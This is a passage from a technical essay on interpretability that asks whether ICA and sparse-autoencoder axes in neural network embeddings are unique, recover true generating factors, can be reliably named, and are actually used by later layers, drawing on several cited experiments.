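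An analyst can use this agreement by pooling features from several SAEs and keeping those that reappear most often. Gerasimov and colleagues built SAEs this way. After brief further training, these were more stable than ordinary SAEs and explained nearly as much variance. For concepts with several dimensions, Bhalla and colleagues instead group features by which ones tend to be active together or to exclude one another. On artificial data, this recovered the original curves even when the SAE had split them among many features. They warn that the method works less reliably in language models, where one feature often responds to parts of several concepts.

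## Whether a unique axis is a concept

Suppose an axis reappears in every run, keeps its high kurtosis on new images, and has very dark photographs at its far end. An analyst who calls it the network's concept of darkness is making four claims.

| Claim | In this example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | The data single out this set of axes | New fits from other starting points and samples, compared with random rotations |
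| Recovery | The axis is one of the factors that generated the images | Data with known factors, or other knowledge of how the data arose |
| Naming | That factor is what people call darkness | Labels tested on new examples from more than one collection |
| Use | The later layers rely on this axis | Interventions that change the output as predicted and little else |

Each claim can be true while the next is false. The identifiability theorems concern uniqueness and recovery, not the words people use or what later layers do with an embedding, so they can't establish naming or use even when all their assumptions hold.

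### Agreement between runs and agreement with the world

Nelson and colleagues define the difference between uniqueness and recovery exactly. Let f and f′ be the embeddings from any two training runs that reach the lowest possible loss, and let H be a set of harmless changes, such as the signed permutations. The embeddings are statistically identifiable up to H, with tolerance ε, if some h in H satisfies

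‖f(x) − h(f′(x))‖ ≤ ε for almost every input x.

Structural identifiability compares each run with the factors u(x) behind the input instead of with another run. For every best run f, some h in H must satisfy

‖h(f(x)) − u(x)‖ ≤ ε for almost every input x.

Structural identifiability up to signed permutations implies statistical identifiability, because two runs that are each within ε of the factors are within 2ε of each other. The converse is false, and Nelson and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. With enough data, least squares returns the same line every time, but that line does not recover the curve.

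Even uniqueness depends on assumptions. By Comon's theorem, independent coordinates are unique, but there may be none if the embeddings are not a linear mixture of independent factors. Nelson and colleagues call the guarantee "vacuous" in that case. Their own theorem about ICA instead assumes that the ICA score has a sharp and unique peak.

An analyst can test that assumption by refitting ICA from new starting points and on new samples. Testing whether ICA has recovered the right factors is harder, because the wrong ones can produce exactly the same embeddings, as they did when darkness influenced roundness.

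### How far separately trained models agree

Nelson and colleagues measured agreement between four pairs of separately trained models. They fitted ICA to each model, paired up the most similar axes, and calculated the average distance between the two models' embeddings of the same input, divided by the largest distance between any two embeddings. For comparison, they paired up the original coordinates, and fitted the best rotation (with a shift and a change of scale) and the best linear map directly to the matched embeddings.

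| Pair of models | Original coordinates | ICA | Best rotation | Best linear map | Gap to best rotation closed by ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M language models | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 25% |
| Masked autoencoders, pair A | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, pair B | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 38% |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 40% |

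A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden patches of an image. ICA found each model's axes without using information about the other model, so the improvement suggests that the models share some non-Gaussian directions. But the agreement is far from complete, since with ICA the two Pythia models' embeddings of the same input were still, on average, a fifth of the cloud's diameter apart.

The best linear map is arguably a fairer limit than the best rotation, because ICA includes whitening, so it can also correct stretching. Measured against that limit, ICA closes only 19% of the gap for Pythia and 25–34% for the other pairs. All the figures come from the data used to train the models, so agreement on new data could be lower.

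Another of their experiments shows that two training runs can agree more closely while their embeddings lose more information. They trained pairs of small autoencoders with two-dimensional embeddings on handwritten digits, and varied how nonlinear the networks were. When the networks were closer to linear, a rotation aligned the two runs better, but the networks reconstructed the digits less accurately.

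### Tests with known factors

Nelson and colleagues prove a theorem about recovering the factors that generate data by using an autoencoder followed by ICA. The theorem requires that the factors be independent and non-Gaussian, that the autoencoder reconstruct its inputs perfectly, and that both the decoder and the process that generates the data roughly preserve small distances. Sliding a white square across a black background satisfies the last condition exactly, because a small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. Enlarging the square satisfies it only approximately, because a larger square has longer edges, so the same increase in width changes more pixels.

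The method was tested on four image collections with known factors. The table gives modularity, which is high when each coordinate contains information about only one factor. The last column shows the best result from three autoencoders designed to separate factors.

| Collection | Plain autoencoder | With ICA | Best specialised autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, simple drawn scenes | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
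| Falcor3D, a rendered living room | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D, a rendered kitchen | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| MPI3D, photographs of a robot | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

ICA more than doubled modularity on Shapes3D and nearly doubled it on Falcor3D, but barely changed it on the photographs, the only real images in the test. QLAE, a method that allows each coordinate only a limited set of values, scored higher than ICA on both Shapes3D (0.95) and MPI3D (0.61). Nelson and colleagues used the true factors to choose the training settings, as is usual in this benchmark. An analyst who doesn't yet know the factors can't do this, so the scores show what the method can achieve under favourable conditions.

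### Cells, plates and a random rotation

The cell microscopy experiment is closer to an analyst's real situation, because nobody knows the true factors. Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers on embeddings from OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells, to detect whether researchers had disrupted a particular gene. Images from different plates (the trays that hold the cells) also differ for technical reasons, so the team tested the classifiers on plates they had not seen in training, where relying on those differences would not help.

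The classifiers were decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time. A rotation preserves the information in an embedding but can make it easier or harder for such a classifier to use. The team also whitened the embeddings and rotated them at random to find out whether ICA's rotation was better than any other.

The score is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen disrupted sample above a randomly chosen undisrupted one, so random guessing scores 0.5. For the gene MTOR, the original embeddings scored 0.663, whitened embeddings with a random rotation 0.679, PCA 0.690 and ICA 0.705. ICA scored highest for all six genes, and its lead over the random rotation ranged from 0.023 to 0.043.

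The control also shows that more than half of the benefit came from whitening, without ICA. The team compared classifiers that used only the most important quarter of the coordinates with classifiers that used the rest. Those using the top quarter scored 16% higher in the original embeddings, 29% higher after whitening and a random rotation, and 39% higher after ICA.

The result is good evidence that ICA's axes are better than arbitrary ones for this task, but it doesn't show that any single axis is a biological factor. As with the removal of backgrounds in Waterbirds, having the useful and the misleading information on different groups of axes would be enough to produce the result.

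### Two sets of names for the same colours

Even perfect recovery of the axes would not settle which concepts a space contains, because people can name the directions in the same space in several ways. Suppose an embedding has three coordinates, for the amounts of red, green and blue light. People also describe colours by brightness and hue. Brightness increases along (1, 1, 1)/√3, and hue is an angle in the plane perpendicular to that direction. Two possible axes in that plane are (1, −1, 0)/√2, from green to red, and (−1, −1, 2)/√6, from yellow to blue.

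Which of these sets ICA returns depends on the pictures. For example, a stage might be lit by a red, a green and a blue lamp whose brightness varies independently. If each lamp's deviation from its average follows a Laplace distribution with variance one, the excess kurtosis is 3 along red, green and blue but only 1 along overall brightness, so ICA returns red, green and blue.

If brightness, green-to-red and yellow-to-blue instead vary independently across a collection, with the same distributions, the excess kurtosis is 3 along those axes and about 1.2 along red, so ICA returns brightness and the two contrasts. The network is the same in both cases, and each time the axes are unique, match the factors behind the pictures and have familiar names. Neither result alone shows that the network represents colour in one way and not the other.

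If the hues were spread evenly around a circle at constant saturation, the data could still fix the brightness axis, but not any axes in the hue plane. Benchmarks with known factors depend on a similar choice by their designers. Shapes3D varies the hue of the floor, so a method that recovered the amount of red in it instead would lose points.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a reason to prefer one set of names over another in some cases. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree" for the scene. To describe a tree on its own, this person would need a second invented word meaning "no sidewalk", and would use two words where "tree" would be enough.

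They turn this idea into a theorem. If every embedding combines at most K directions from a suitable dictionary (a set of directions), and the inputs cover all combinations of K features richly enough, then no other dictionary can reproduce every embedding with fewer directions per input. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many directions for some inputs. The argument works against "sidewalktree" because most scenes contain few of the things we have words for. It can't settle the colour example, because a typical colour has a nonzero value on all three axes of either set.

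### One network, several collections

In practice, the axes and their names can also change with the collection of texts. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in the language model BERT. For one neuron, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described dated events, such as an air battle in 1940, and those from novels described people taking things out of coats and briefcases. Each list would have suggested a different plausible label.

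Across four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top-ten lists. They also did so in 82% of the lists for random directions, tested as a control, and in 14% of lists of randomly chosen sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that each collection occupies its own region of the embedding space, and that neighbouring sentences within a region tend to be similar. The sentences farthest along almost any direction may therefore have something in common, so a coherent list of top examples is weak evidence that an axis is special.

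They distinguish global concept directions from dataset-level ones. Moving along a global direction makes a concept more common from any starting point, while moving along a dataset-level direction does so only in the region that one dataset occupies. To look for both, they checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 27.0% of the pairs of words and neurons in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages, but for only 7.4% in both collections. In 5.9% of all pairs, the word's frequency rose in both collections or fell in both, compared with about 3% expected if the collections were unrelated, so some directions seem to be global.

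Myntti and colleagues had the same problem when they fitted ICA to the questions and answers of a science test. On the axis that best separated the two, the highest-scoring words were about animals, shapes and units, which are common answers in that test. The axis may distinguish answers from questions in this collection without representing "answer" in general. For two other data sets, the top words had no clear theme, and the team concedes that the quality of the explanations is "heavily model and dataset-dependent".

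Peng and colleagues found more encouraging results for sparse dictionaries. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on embeddings from two large text-embedding models, using five overlapping or separate collections. One collection contained data sets built from Wikipedia, and another excluded them. Between 26% and 59% of the directions in one collection's SAE matched a direction in another's with a cosine of at least 0.7. For PCA, the share was never above 15%, and the median was 1%.

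Features that were common in both collections were more likely to match, as their theory predicts. They did not test ICA, and many SAE directions depended on the collection. An analyst should therefore refit the axes on a collection about different subjects before attributing them to the network in general.

### Position in a text and oversized activations

Some axes are unique and easy to name but are still doubtful as concepts. Liu and Han found axes in GPT-2 that respond to words near the start of a document. They traced four uses of "bank" in one paragraph. At the first use, such an axis was among the five strongest in five of the six layers they display. At the later uses, no such axis was among the five strongest. Position does influence the activations, and "early in the document" is a good name for these axes, but the name describes where a word stands in an excerpt, not what the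 text is about.

The prominence of such an axis also depends on how long the analyst's excerpts are. Suppose an axis marks the first ten tokens of each excerpt. Its excess kurtosis is about 97 with excerpts of 1,024 tokens, but 1.6 with excerpts of 64 tokens, and Varimax might then mix it with other axes. Liu and Han truncated their documents at 1,024 tokens, and a different limit could have produced different axes from the same model.

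An axis that points toward a few very large activations can have very high kurtosis and reappear in every fit, which is one reason to equalise the activations' lengths before fitting, as Liu and Han did. Such an axis might be important to the model's computation even if it doesn't correspond to any property of the text that a person could name.

### Putting a name to the test

A label is more convincing if it predicts what happens on new examples. Liu and Han tested an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B that a public website had labelled "positive affirmations and encouragement". They suspected that the feature responded to stories about women. Its activation was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman passionate about books, travel, beauty and cheese, 77.0 when they changed the subject to a man, and 40.75 when the man was instead passionate about cars, football and video games.

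All three sentences are about equally encouraging, so the original label is probably too simple. But the new label doesn't fit perfectly either, because changing the interests lowered the activation by about 36, while changing the person's sex lowered it by only 22.5. The feature may respond to interests that are stereotypically associated with women. More sentences that vary one property at a time could test this.

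A stricter test would use labelled examples that nobody consulted when choosing the name, and raters who don't know which name the analyst prefers. The same annotators should also try to name the axes of random rotations of the same embeddings. If their names for the random axes predict new examples just as well, success with the ICA axes is not evidence for ICA.

### Does the model use the axis?

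Reading a property off an embedding shows that the information is there, but later layers may not use it, or may use a different direction. To test this, researchers change the embedding and observe the effect on the model's output. Mueller and colleagues did this with SAE features that mostly responded to a single concept, and found that steering one of them often changed other concepts too.

They had expected the features to be selective, because the features had scored well on tests of how cleanly they separated the concepts. One possible explanation is that, as Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov found earlier, the features that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. An axis can therefore be correctly named for the concept it detects, even if changing it does not control that concept in the output.

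Some concepts were easier to isolate than others. Mueller and colleagues divided the effect of a concept's own feature on that concept by the combined effects of the other concepts' features on it. The average ratios ranged from 0.23 to 0.76, but the best concept reached 1.67. Their steering was far stronger than a feature's normal activity, so the results may not show how the models ordinarily use the features.

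An intervention can also succeed along an axis that the model never normally uses. Suppose that a two-dimensional embedding is (1, 0) for every dark image and (−1, 0) for every light one, and that the later layers use only the second coordinate. The output then does not depend on darkness. But projection onto the axis (1, 1)/√2 still separates dark images from light ones perfectly. If we replace a light image's component along this axis with a dark image's, the embedding changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second coordinate is no longer zero, so the output may change, and it would look as though the network had been using darkness.

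Researchers disagree about how serious such cases are. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions on subspaces can create "interpretability illusions". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the cases seen in practice to how the earlier paper trained and evaluated its method.

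Interventions are still useful despite the dispute, but it affects how to design them. The altered embeddings should stay close to those that real inputs produce. Researchers should measure effects on several concepts and compare the axis with random directions in the same subspace. If darkness is supposed to explain why the classifier labeled an image a jack-o'-lantern, lowering the darkness coordinate within its normal range should make that label less likely and leave unrelated labels mostly unchanged.

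### Useful axes without true factors

Analysts may not need true factors. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations instead of a complete list of the features a model truly uses. ICA axes could be treated the same way. In the microscopy experiment, they improved predictions on new plates although nobody had named them. Stable axes also let different teams refer to the same coordinate, and sparse ones let them describe an embedding with a few numbers.

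The axes' dependence on the data can be an advantage. Liu and Han suggest that because ICA takes little computation to fit, researchers could rerun it for each new task or collection to find the directions that matter there. Someone studying medical records, for example, may care more about what distinguishes those records than about finding axes that would also suit novels.

This is a good defence as long as the goal is measurable, such as accuracy on new plates. Researchers can then compare ICA with PCA and random rotations and keep whichever works best, without making any claim about recovery and often without making one about naming.

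Explaining a particular mistake, such as the misclassified traffic light, requires more than a stable axis. A stable axis that mixed darkness and roundness could predict the classifier's errors well on similar photographs and still lead an engineer to the wrong remedy. To find the right one, the engineer would need to vary darkness and roundness separately in the pictures and check which changes the label.
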